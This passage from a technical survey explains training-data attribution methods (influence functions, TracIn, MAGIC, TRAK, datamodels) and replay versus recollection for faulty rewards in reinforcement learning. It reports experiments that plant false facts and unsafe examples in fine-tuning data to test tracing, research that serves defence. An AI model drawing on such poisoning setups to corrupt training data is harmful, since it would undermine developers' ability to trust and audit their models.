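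A neural network's curvature can also be zero or negative in some directions, and then the formula gives no sensible answer. The usual substitute is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss. For the usual losses, this curvature is never negative. Practitioners then add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that none is completely flat. Damping also shrinks the estimates. In the example with 5 corrupted numbers, damping of 0.25 changes the estimate from −0.475 to −0.38.

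*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix for language models and replaces LiSSA with an approximation called EK-FAC. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the work covered models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC builds on another approximation, K-FAC, which ignores curvature between layers. Within each layer, K-FAC replaces the full table with two small ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table has 10¹² entries. The two small tables have 2 million entries in total, and K-FAC can invert them separately. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one again from the data.

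Heo and colleagues note in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) that EK-FAC provably approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix at least as well as K-FAC, measured by total squared error over the entries. But a closer approximation doesn't always give better influence scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares ignoring curvature in language models with using K-FAC or TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. The comparison omits the EK-FAC correction, which takes another pass over the training data, because it had not clearly improved the results.

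Each query also needs the gradient of every candidate training example, which for a million examples and a billion parameters is 10¹⁵ numbers. Recent methods therefore compress each gradient before storing it. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a method that projects each gradient onto a limited number of EK-FAC directions and stores one bit per direction. The query's gradient is projected the same way but kept at full precision, and the score is a scaled product of the two. A developer can then use the stored bits to investigate many behaviours without processing the training data again.

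### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Basu, Pope and Feizi tested Koh and Liang's method against retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) and found that its accuracy depends heavily on how the network was trained. They compared the estimated and actual effects of the most influential training images in a small image network. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Without it, the estimates were poor for every test image. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, which makes the loss more like the single bowl that the derivation assumes.

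Researchers disagree about what else makes the estimates fail. Basu and colleagues blamed the width and depth of the network, but Bae and colleagues found no strong link with depth. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between networks trained with and without weight decay, or with and without averaging the parameters over training.

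Bae and colleagues asked why the estimates and retraining disagree, and divided the gap into five parts. They regard three of these as differences in the question:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes movement from the finished model, and in a neural network the two can end in different places.
- Damping penalises distance from the current parameters.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so a model retrained from its current state changes partly because it trains for longer.

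The other two parts are calculation errors from the straight-line approximation and the incomplete inversion of the curvature. In every network tested, the three differences in the question accounted for most of the gap.

They then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response. It is the model that results from raising the loss on the removed example while penalizing changes to the model's predictions on the training data and to its parameters. In the earlier example, with 5 corrupted numbers and damping of 0.25, the formula estimates a clean mean of 0.12. This is close to the exact proximal Bregman response of 0.104, but both are some way from the 0 that retraining gives.

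Bae and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. For each of several networks, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three references. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement up to scale.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
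| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions per network, correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so most of the correlations with retraining are hard to distinguish from zero. Correlations with the proximal Bregman response are high throughout, though rank correlations were lower, at 0.52 for LeNet. For logistic regression, the gaps were all small and the estimates matched retraining.

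Bae and colleagues argue that the response near the current model is good enough for many uses, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less reliable for measuring what a fault did during training. If corrupted data moved the model into a different region of the loss surface early in training, the model that clean data would have produced may be far from the current one. The two penalties would then keep the estimated effect small even if the fault had done a lot of harm.

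Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead blame the failed tests on variation between seeds, which hides the effect of removing one example. They also derive influence functions without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. If the step size shrinks gradually towards zero and training settles at some low point, the effect of an example, traced through every training step, converges to the influence-function value plus a part along flat directions. On the concrete data, the traced effects and the influence-function values had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat part hardly affected the measurement. The proof assumes longer training than many developers give their models.

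Their result suggests a way to estimate the range of models that clean training would have produced. The developer trains several models on the faulty data and shifts each by its estimated response, which gives an approximate sample from that range. A company that has trained only one large model gets a single point and can't estimate the spread.

That variation matters less when a fault affects a large part of the data, but such a fault also moves the model further from the point where the formula holds. Zhu and Cangelosi tested influence scores on large changes to the data. They trained image classifiers on 100 random halves of each dataset and compared the actual outputs with those the scores predicted. The rank correlation was 0.50 on handwritten digits, 0.47 on clothing, 0.46 on flowers and 0.43 on food. Influence scores this rough can help a developer decide which data to examine, but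 they can't show that a fault's effect is below a limit.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Finding bad labels is easier, since it needs only a ranking that puts likely errors first. One common score is self-influence, which measures how much giving an example more weight would reduce the loss on that example. A wrong label usually conflicts with the patterns in the rest of the data, so fitting it takes a larger change to the model, and the example's self-influence is high.

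In the 100 numbers, self-influence is the squared distance from the mean. With 5 numbers changed to 10, a corrupted number scores 90.25 and a clean one 0.25. With 30 corrupted, the scores are 49 and 9. With 50, they are equal, and beyond that the clean numbers score higher and look like the errors. Systematic mislabelling can create the same problem in a real dataset. If annotators labelled most pictures of one kind of maple "oak", the few correct labels would look like the errors.

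Zhu and Cangelosi also ranked the original MNIST digits, which they had not corrupted, by self-influence. They judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. The method can therefore find naturally occurring errors, though the sample is tiny and doesn't show how many errors it missed.

To test detection with a trusted set, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and gave 20% of them wrong labels. The trusted set was another 5,000 photographs with verified labels. They ranked the training photographs by how much they estimated each one harmed the model's behaviour on the trusted set. To save computation, they calculated influence only for the network's last block and output layer. They repeated the experiment with three seeds.

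When influence functions ranked the training examples using the hard margin as the behaviour, 99% of the top 1% had wrong labels, as did 94% of the top 5% and 78% of the top 10%, compared with about 20% of a random selection. The figure for the top 10% fell to 65% with the loss as the behaviour and to 49% with the logit. A method that uses saved checkpoints had the best result for the top 10%, at 83%. The developer therefore has to choose the behaviour and the method together, and would need a sample of known errors to find which pair works best.

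The top 10% is 4,500 photographs, of which about 3,500 (78%) had wrong labels. Even at that rate, removing them all would leave some 5,500 of the roughly 9,000 wrong labels in the data and discard about 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10% and retrained, test accuracy rose by 2.21 percentage points, whereas removing a random 10% lowered it.

Other tests also show that results depend on the data. When Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of MNIST, f-INE recovered the mislabelled digits slightly better than influence functions did, by 3.83% on average. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that influence functions found over 90% of mislabelled MNIST digits while flagging fewer than 1% of correct ones. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still scored higher on average, but their scores overlapped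 much more with those of correct images. The paper suggests that this may be due to limited training data, a more complex model and a curvature estimate restricted to the last layer.

Even a low rate of false alarms can lead to a lot of wasted checking when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of the labels in a set of 100,000 are wrong, and the method finds 90% of them while flagging 1% of the correct ones. It would flag 900 wrong labels and 990 correct ones, so more than half of a reviewer's checks would be wasted, and deleting every flagged example without review would remove more good data than bad.

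## Estimating the effect from saved checkpoints and small retraining runs

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they don't account for when the corrupted data appeared. A bad batch may do little lasting harm early in training, because later batches correct it, but a lot on the last day. Developers can use the checkpoints they usually save during training to trace an example's effect through the run. They can also train many new models on random subsets of the data and fit a formula that predicts a model's behaviour from which examples it was trained on.

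### Adding up gradient products

Each training step on an example slightly changes the loss on any test question. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method called TracIn that adds up these changes over all the steps that used the example. To avoid measuring the loss before and after every step, TracIn estimates each change from two gradients:

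fall in test loss ≈ step size × ∇L(test question) · ∇L(training example)

A positive product means the step helped with the test question, and a negative one means it hurt. If the step used a batch, the developer divides by the batch size.

TracIn's sum estimates the effect an example had when the model trained on it, which can differ greatly from the effect that remains at the end of training. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and a loss of ½(θ − x)². It starts at θ = 4 and trains on 10, 0 and 0 in turn with a step size of 0.5, where the 10 is an error. θ moves from 4 to 7, then to 3.5 and 1.75. At the start, the gradient is −6 for the 10 and 4 for a correct reading of 0, so TracIn estimates that the 10 raised the loss on the correct reading by 0.5 × 4 × 6 = 12. The loss did rise steeply in that step, from 8 to 24.5, but training on the two zeros then undid most of the damage. The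 final loss is 1.53, compared with 0.5 if the model had trained only on the two zeros.

Few developers save the parameters at every step, so the usual version adds up the gradient products at a handful of checkpoints. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that this treats every example as if the model had seen it exactly once between consecutive checkpoints. Many practitioners use only the last checkpoint, a shortcut called Grad-Dot. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the version that uses every step almost always gives two identical examples different scores, because the model sees them at different points in training, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. The checkpoint score is therefore closer to an average over many random training orders, but it is less informative about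 one particular run.

A developer can apply TracIn long after a run, given the training data, some checkpoints and the step sizes. It requires computing one gradient per training example at each checkpoint. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that TracIn identified mislabelled examples better than influence functions did in the original tests. However, the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Outliers with very large gradients can also get inflated scores.

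### Following a change through the whole run

Unrolled differentiation follows a small change through every later step. Suppose the developer lowers the weight of an example z by ε wherever it appears, in batches of b examples. If δ is the resulting shift in the parameters, each training step updates it like this:

new δ = δ − step size × Hδ + (step size × ε/b) × ∇L(z)

H is the curvature of the batch loss at that step. The middle term describes how later training shrinks the shift, or enlarges it where the curvature is negative. The last term applies only when the batch contains z. Setting ε to 1 removes z.

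In the small example, both the curvature and b are 1. Removing the 10 shifts θ by 0.5 × −6 = −3 at the first step, and the next two steps halve this to −1.5 and then −0.75. The predicted final value is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1, exactly what training without the bad number gives. If the model had trained on the 10 last, it would have ended at 5.5 instead of 1, so the same error would have shifted θ by 4.5, six times as much. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) lists an example's position and changes in the step size among the details that unrolling can capture. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolling also doesn't require training to have reached the lowest point of the loss.

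Tracing every training step takes a lot of computation. A method called SOURCE instead divides the run into segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one, so the developer can calculate the combined effect of thousands of steps from a few checkpoints. If removing an example changes the gradient by 1 at every step, in a direction with curvature 0.01 and with a step size of 0.1, the shift after 1,000 steps is 100 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 63. The influence-function formula divides by the curvature and gives 100, which training would approach only if it continued indefinitely. The two results agree in a direction with curvature 1, where the shift settles within a few dozen steps. SOURCE needs checkpoints, step sizes and the length of each segment, but not the exact order of the data.

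Following δ forwards takes a separate pass for every example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) runs the calculation backwards, from the gradient of the measured behaviour at the finished model, to find how much a push at each step would have changed the result. In the small example, the gradient of the loss at the end is 1.75. Going back over two steps halves it twice, to 0.44, and multiplying by the shift of −3 predicts that removing the bad number lowers the loss by 1.31. The true fall is 1.03, because the loss is curved and the prediction is linear. One backward pass gives every example a score, and the sum of a group's scores predicts the effect of removing that group.

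The backward pass needs the parameters at every step, in reverse order. Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, so each saved state of a billion-parameter model holds 3 billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Saving every state in a 30,000-step run would take 360 terabytes. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on training robots by imitation, describes how an algorithm called REPLAY avoids this by saving a few checkpoints and re-running the steps between them. A hundred checkpoints would need 1.2 terabytes. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), REPLAY takes about as much computation as training, and a developer has to run it for each behaviour measured. The re-run steps must also match the original run exactly, including the optimiser state.

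MAGIC predicts how one specific model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the data order, so that only the training data can change the result. This removes the variation between seeds, so the prediction doesn't show how widely clean models vary. To predict the average over clean models, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest repeating the calculation with several seeds, which requires several training runs.

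The method also works only if a small change in an example's weight has a small and steady effect on the result. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, though developers can often modify them so that they do. They have to do this before training, so it can't help a developer who discovers a fault in a finished model.

### Training on random subsets

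A datamodel is a formula that predicts a trained model's behaviour from the list of examples in its training set. To build one, a developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, measures each model, and fits a score to every example so that the scores of the examples in a subset add up to the measured result. For example, if leaving out batch P lowers the rate of harmful replies by 3 points and leaving out batch Q lowers it by 1 point, the formula predicts a fall of 4 points when both are left out.

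A formula that adds up the scores of training batches gives a wrong prediction if the batches interact. In an extreme case from Goel and colleagues, retraining without half of the poisoned images brought no improvement, while retraining without 80% or more of them did. The formula would have predicted that removing half of the images would bring half the benefit of removing them all.

The number of runs can also be very large. Each run gives one equation, and every example has an unknown score, so a direct fit needs at least as many runs as examples. Fewer are enough if only a few examples matter for a given behaviour. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 617 subsets would be enough, up to a constant factor, for 11.4 million examples of which 50 matter. If a fault affects a tenth of the data, too many examples matter for this reduction to apply. But if the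 developer already knows which data is faulty, a single score for the whole group is enough, and the developer only needs to compare runs with and without that data.

To approximate retraining in less time, Dagli and colleagues freeze one model and learn, for each subset of the training data, a small adjustment to its internal activations that imitates training on that subset. On language models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, they report closer agreement with retraining than the strongest earlier methods achieved, in less than a twelfth of the time.

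TRAK, another way to approximate a datamodel, starts from the finished model. It treats the network's output as linear in its parameters near their final values, so the problem resembles logistic regression with each example's gradient as the input. It then compresses the gradients by random projection and applies the influence formula, which works well for logistic regression. Averaging the scores over several trained models makes them more stable, but each extra model requires another training run. Like influence functions, TRAK can be less accurate when the clean counterpart is far from the finished model.

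### Testing predictions against retraining

The usual test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data. They predict each model's result on a test question by adding up the method's scores for the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, usually averaged over many test questions. It is 1 when both put the subsets in the same order and around 0 when the predictions are no better than chance.

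Suppose researchers remove five random groups of examples, one at a time, and retrain after each removal. The figures are invented.

| Group removed | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.45 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.31 | 5 | 4 |

In four of the five rows the ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8, which is high for a method of this kind. Yet every prediction is too small by a factor of 4 to 12. A developer who needs to know whether a fault's effect is below a limit would get the wrong answer from a method with an excellent LDS. The test also uses random groups, as Choi and colleagues' experiment does, and real faults seldom resemble them.

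MAGIC predicted both the order and the size of effects well in tests by Ilyas and Engstrom. They removed random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image network and compared the predicted losses with the losses after retraining. The correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, trained on instructions and replies, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

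A longer run gave much worse results. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter language model from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and applied MAGIC to all 30,518 steps. The quantity that the backward pass carries grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, more than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the growth removed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets, too few to distinguish a modest correlation from none.

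MAGIC worked on short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues applied it to four 100-step windows in a model of 152 million parameters, each starting from a checkpoint, and compared its predictions with the results of retraining on 48 subsets per window. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 steps, though the batch size changed too. So a developer who knows when a fault entered training might be able to estimate its effect over the next hundred steps, but not its effect on the finished model.

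The scores also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, correlations between the rankings of the same blocks of training text ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Broader patterns carried over, such as which kinds of data had the most extreme scores. Worked arithmetic examples were among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was near zero. But after the worked examples were deleted for eight passes through the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size.

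### The records a developer needs

Whether these methods can help after a fault comes to light depends largely on what the developer saved before anyone knew of it.

| Method | What the developer needs | Main cost | Usable after the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Data, several checkpoints, step sizes | One gradient per example per checkpoint | Yes, if the checkpoints exist |
| SOURCE | As for TracIn, plus the length of each segment | Gradients and curvature for each segment | Yes, if the checkpoints exist |
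| MAGIC | Data in exact order, checkpoints with optimiser state, seeds, software, a suitable recipe | About one training run per behaviour | Only if the developer can re-execute the run |
| Datamodels | Data and training recipe | Often hundreds of training runs or more | Yes |
| TRAK | Data and the finished model | One compressed gradient per example, plus any extra models | Yes |

To keep all of these options open, a developer would need to save:

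- the training data, including examples that later cleaning removed, with an identifier for each one
- the contents and order of every batch
- checkpoints at regular intervals, with the optimiser state as well as the parameters
- the step sizes, other settings, random seeds and software versions
- for reinforcement learning, every prompt, reply and reward, and the code that computed the rewards.

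A complete log may not be enough in reinforcement learning, because a model trained with correct rewards would have written different replies. A full checkpoint from before the fault lets the developer rerun only the affected stage of training. Checkpoints take the most storage, since the optimiser state makes each one about three times as large. The batch order takes little space, and a developer who loses it cannot reproduce the original run exactly.

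### Tracing planted errors in language models

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods trace deliberately planted errors. They fine-tuned language models on 5,473 short factual examples. About 2,500 of these concerned 20 chosen entities, and in half of them the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, always making the same swap, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". After this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave the planted wrong answer to 43.6% of the test questions, compared with 1.9% without it.

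For each entity, they then removed the ten examples that a method ranked as most influential and retrained the model. The table shows how often the retrained model still gave the wrong answer to questions where the original model had always given it.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
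| Similarity of internal states | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Grad-Dot | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not run |

Gradient similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, was the best or nearly the best method on every model. But the researchers did not run a control that removed random examples. They chose questions that the old model always got wrong, and some of those answers would probably have changed after any retraining. Each entity also had equal numbers of true and false examples, so removing ten false ones may have been enough to shift the model back to the true answer. A fault could be harder to remove if the training data had no correct examples to counteract it.

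Jiao and colleagues also added fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless conversations and scored how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the 8-billion-parameter model, LESS scored 0.627, but only 0.372 when the data also included polite refusals of unsafe requests, because the refusals resemble the unsafe examples in style. Wildguard, a model built to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them, and it needed no information about how the model was trained. If the developer can describe the bad content, searching for it directly may work better than tracing its influence.

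Retraining gave erratic results in this test. The 8-billion-parameter model complied fully with 40.7% of one set of unsafe requests after training on all the data, and with 32.0% after training on harmless data alone. Removing 30 examples that LESS picked lowered the figure to 22.7%. Since the data contained 97 unsafe examples, removing at most 30 of them should not work better than removing them all. The difference probably reflects variation between training runs, since the researchers averaged only over repeated tests of each finished model.

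Each gradient method took 8 to 9 hours on one graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 24 hours for the fine-tuning. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation to run on that model. DATE-LM does not include TRAK, SOURCE or MAGIC.

### Repeated facts and confident models

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TRAK and SOURCE in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on documents containing made-up facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. They then used each method to find the documents behind an answer. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, but with 50 per fact it found fewer than 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. The other gradient-based methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, stayed below 35% throughout. These methods did worst when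 many documents repeated the same fact, and real faults often repeat the same error in many examples. Keyword search did well because the made-up names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

Part of the problem is that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If a model has learned a false statement so well that p is 0.99, the token that states it counts for only a hundredth of its full weight, so well-learned errors are harder to trace. Yu and colleagues switched to the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks this factor. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. Together, the two changes raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

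The change of loss was checked by retraining on a separate set of real facts, with eight seeds per test. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy on those facts by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with the old one. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the reduction from 30% to 46%.

### How far the methods agree

Agreement between several methods may offer a developer without the budget for retraining only limited reassurance, because methods can agree when they rely on the same kind of information. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or shared words. For each pair of methods,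 the researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training documents the other would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. It rarely exceeded 65% when they used different kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even related methods can disagree about whether an example helps or harms. Gradient similarity and an influence-function method predicted each other's pairwise choices well, but the average correlation between their full rankings was negligible. The pairwise test lets the researchers reverse one method's order separately for each question, so 75% accuracy corresponds to a Kendall's τ of either 0.5 or −0.5. The near-zero average therefore suggests that the two methods often gave similar orders for some questions and opposite orders for others.

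Schoenegger and Roth did not compare any method with retraining, so their results can't show which methods are accurate. Agreement between two gradient methods is weak evidence of accuracy because both may make the same error.

### The sizes of model tested

The largest models in these three comparisons had 8 billion parameters, and the tests that followed training from scratch used models with 86 million to 1.38 billion. Meta has released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, about 50 times the size of the one Jiao and colleagues tested, and the companies behind the best-known commercial models generally do not publish the sizes of their models. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, but Jiao and colleagues describe those results as mainly qualitative.

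The gap is also larger than parameter counts indicate. All three comparisons used models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, so the methods had to account for changes in only a small part of each model. The methods also traced only thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while a commercial model's pretraining data contains trillions of tokens.

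## Faulty rewards in reinforcement learning

Influence functions, TracIn and unrolled differentiation all treat the later training data as fixed, which is reasonable for fine-tuning on a set of documents chosen in advance. In reinforcement learning, a faulty reward also changes the replies that the model learns from next. If a developer deletes the faulty episodes from the log and repeats the remaining steps, the new model still learns from replies that a model trained without the faulty rewards might never have written.

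### Replay and recollection

A developer can imagine the run without the fault in two ways. Replay keeps all later training data as logged, while recollection lets the corrected model generate its own later data. Rege defines both for learners in general. Because recollected data is random, the result of recollection is an average over everything that could have happened after the fault.

The two can differ even in a very small case. Take Rege's learner that chooses twice between two slot machines, and suppose that machine 1 never pays and machine 2 always does. The learner's only parameter is its chance of choosing machine 1, which starts at 50%. Under Rege's update rule, a loss changes nothing. A win raises the log-odds of the chosen machine (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing it to the chance of not choosing it) by the step size divided by the chance of that choice, so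 a win on an unlikely choice has a larger effect. The payouts and the step size are invented, and the step size is 0.55, or half the natural logarithm of 3, to give round results.

In round 1 the learner chooses machine 1 and a bug records a win. The log-odds rise from 0 to 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, which takes the chance of choosing machine 1 to 75%. Without the bug it would have stayed at 50%. Round 2 has two possible outcomes:

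| Round 2 | Probability with the bug | Probability without it | Final chance of machine 1 with the bug | Final chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1, loss | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Machine 2, win | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose the learner chose machine 2 in round 2 and won, so that it finished at 25%. Replay gives the corrected learner the same choice and the same win, so it also finishes at 25%, and replay measures no effect from the bug. Recollection lets the corrected learner choose again, and on average it finishes at 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 37.5%. The learner with the bug finishes on average at 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5%, so the bug adds 25 points.

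Rege proves that the total effect of a small change splits into two parts:

total effect = average replay effect + effect of the shift in later data

The split is exact in this example even though the change is large. Replay gives an effect of 25 points when the learner chooses machine 1 in round 2 and zero when it chooses machine 2, for an average of 18.75 points. The other 6.25 points arise because the bug makes the learner 25 points more likely to choose machine 1 again, and that choice leaves a corrected learner 25 points higher than choosing machine 2 would (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). The second part is zero when the dataset is fixed.

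### When complete records are not enough

Better records of the actual run are not always enough to determine the total effect of a fault. Rege imagines a developer who knows the probability of every possible continuation of the run after the faulty event and, for each continuation, how any change in that event's weight would affect the final model. Two training setups can be identical in all these respects and still differ in the total effect of the fault.

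The proof uses a learner whose state is a single number, 0 in the actual run and −1 if the developer removes the first event. The environment then returns 0 or 1 as the final result. The chance of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−γ × state)), where γ sets how strongly the environment reacts to the learner. In the actual run the state is 0, so the chance is 50% whatever γ is, and replaying the run with either recorded outcome reproduces that outcome. Removing the event leaves the chance at 50% if γ is 0, but changes it to 12% if γ is 2 and to 88% if γ is −2. A developer could repeat the actual run thousands of times and learn nothing about γ. The effect of removing the event is therefore not identified, meaning that the records are consistent with more than one value of it.

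Rege also gives conditions under which the effect is identified. The model must influence its later data only through its own actions, and the developer must know the probability the model gave to each action. The environment may react to those actions or to anything else in the log, but not directly to the model's parameters. The developer must also know the update rule and be able to compute the measured behaviour of each final model. Any sequence of events that the corrected model could produce must have had some chance of occurring in the actual run, a condition called overlap.

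The developer can then reweight the recorded data to imitate recollection without a new run. In the slot-machine example, the learner with the bug chose machine 1 in round 2 with probability 75%, and the corrected learner would have chosen it with probability 50%. Runs with machine 1 get a weight of 50/75, or 2/3, and runs with machine 2 get a weight of 50/25, or 2. The corrected learner's average result is then 0.75 × 2/3 × 50% + 0.25 × 2 × 25% = 37.5%, the same as under recollection.

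### When replay gets the direction wrong

Replay can also suggest that a fault made a behaviour less likely when the fault made it more likely. Rege proves this can happen for the two-machine learner when the second step is large. Suppose the learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing machine 1, chooses it, and receives a false win that raises the chance to 50%. In round 2, both machines always pay, and the step size is 1.5.

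| Machine chosen in round 2 | Probability with the false win | Probability without it | Final chance of machine 1 with the false win | Final chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

With the false win, the learner's final chance averages 50%. Replay trains the corrected learner on the same round-2 data, half of it from each machine, and its final chance averages 51.8%. By this measure, the false win lowered the final chance by 1.8 points. Under recollection, the corrected learner's final chance is 28.1%, so the false win raised it by 21.9 points.

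The reversal comes from the rule that a win on an unlikely choice counts for more. Replay gives the corrected learner a recorded win on machine 1 at a time when it had only a 25% chance of choosing that machine, and the win moves its log-odds by 6 instead of 3. In a real rerun, it would have chosen machine 1 half as often and would seldom have received that push. Rege's proof concerns a small change in the weight of the first win, but removing the win completely gives the same reversal here. (The main text of the paper explains the result with a first-round loss, which under its own update rule would have changed nothing. The proof uses a win.)

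For this type of learner, Rege proves that the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the step size, as long as the chance of each choice stays above a fixed floor. However, the bound on the gap also grows with the number of remaining rounds. For example, if the floor is 25%, the step size is a constant 0.01 and the behaviour is the final chance of choosing machine 1, the replay effect of one event is at most about 0.01. The bound on the gap is 0.04 with 10 rounds left and 4 with 100 rounds left. The bound of 4 is uninformative, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The true gap may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that in a long run.

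### Which conditions language-model training meets

Ordinary training on single replies comes close to the case in which the effect is identified. The developer chooses the prompts, the model samples each reply with probabilities that the developer can compute, and the reward depends only on the prompt and the reply. A curriculum that picks prompts by their recorded pass rates also fits this case, because its choices depend only on the log. The case no longer applies if people or other systems react to the model in unrecorded ways. For example, users whose conversations supply the prompts may ask for different things as the model changes.

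Overlap is more doubtful. If the model can choose any token at each step, every reply has some chance of occurring, but many sampling rules exclude the least likely tokens. A corrected model might then write replies that the actual model could not have written. Even where overlap holds, the weights can become extreme. If the corrected model gives each token of a 1,000-token reply a probability 1% lower, the reply's weight is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Over many rounds, a few recorded replies would dominate the average and make the estimate very noisy. The developer would also have to work out the corrected model's final parameters for each recorded continuation, and normally has only one run to reweight.

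Rege's results concern a single event in an environment whose rules stay the same. A bug in reward code, like the one Anthropic disclosed, affects many episodes, and the clean counterpart would have been trained with the correct code in every later round too. If the developer kept the replies and the correct code always gives the same reply the same score, rescoring them is easy. But training again on the rescored replies is still replay, because the model trained on faulty rewards wrote them.

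The small-step theorem offers even less assurance. Developers use small step sizes for language models, but they take thousands of steps. The theorem also requires each choice to keep a minimum probability, which is unrealistic when nearly every complete reply has a tiny probability. Rege proves the theorem only for a learner with one parameter and two choices. The theorem makes it plausible that replay is adequate for a short stretch of training with small steps, but experiments have to show how far that extends.

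### Testing the shift in later data

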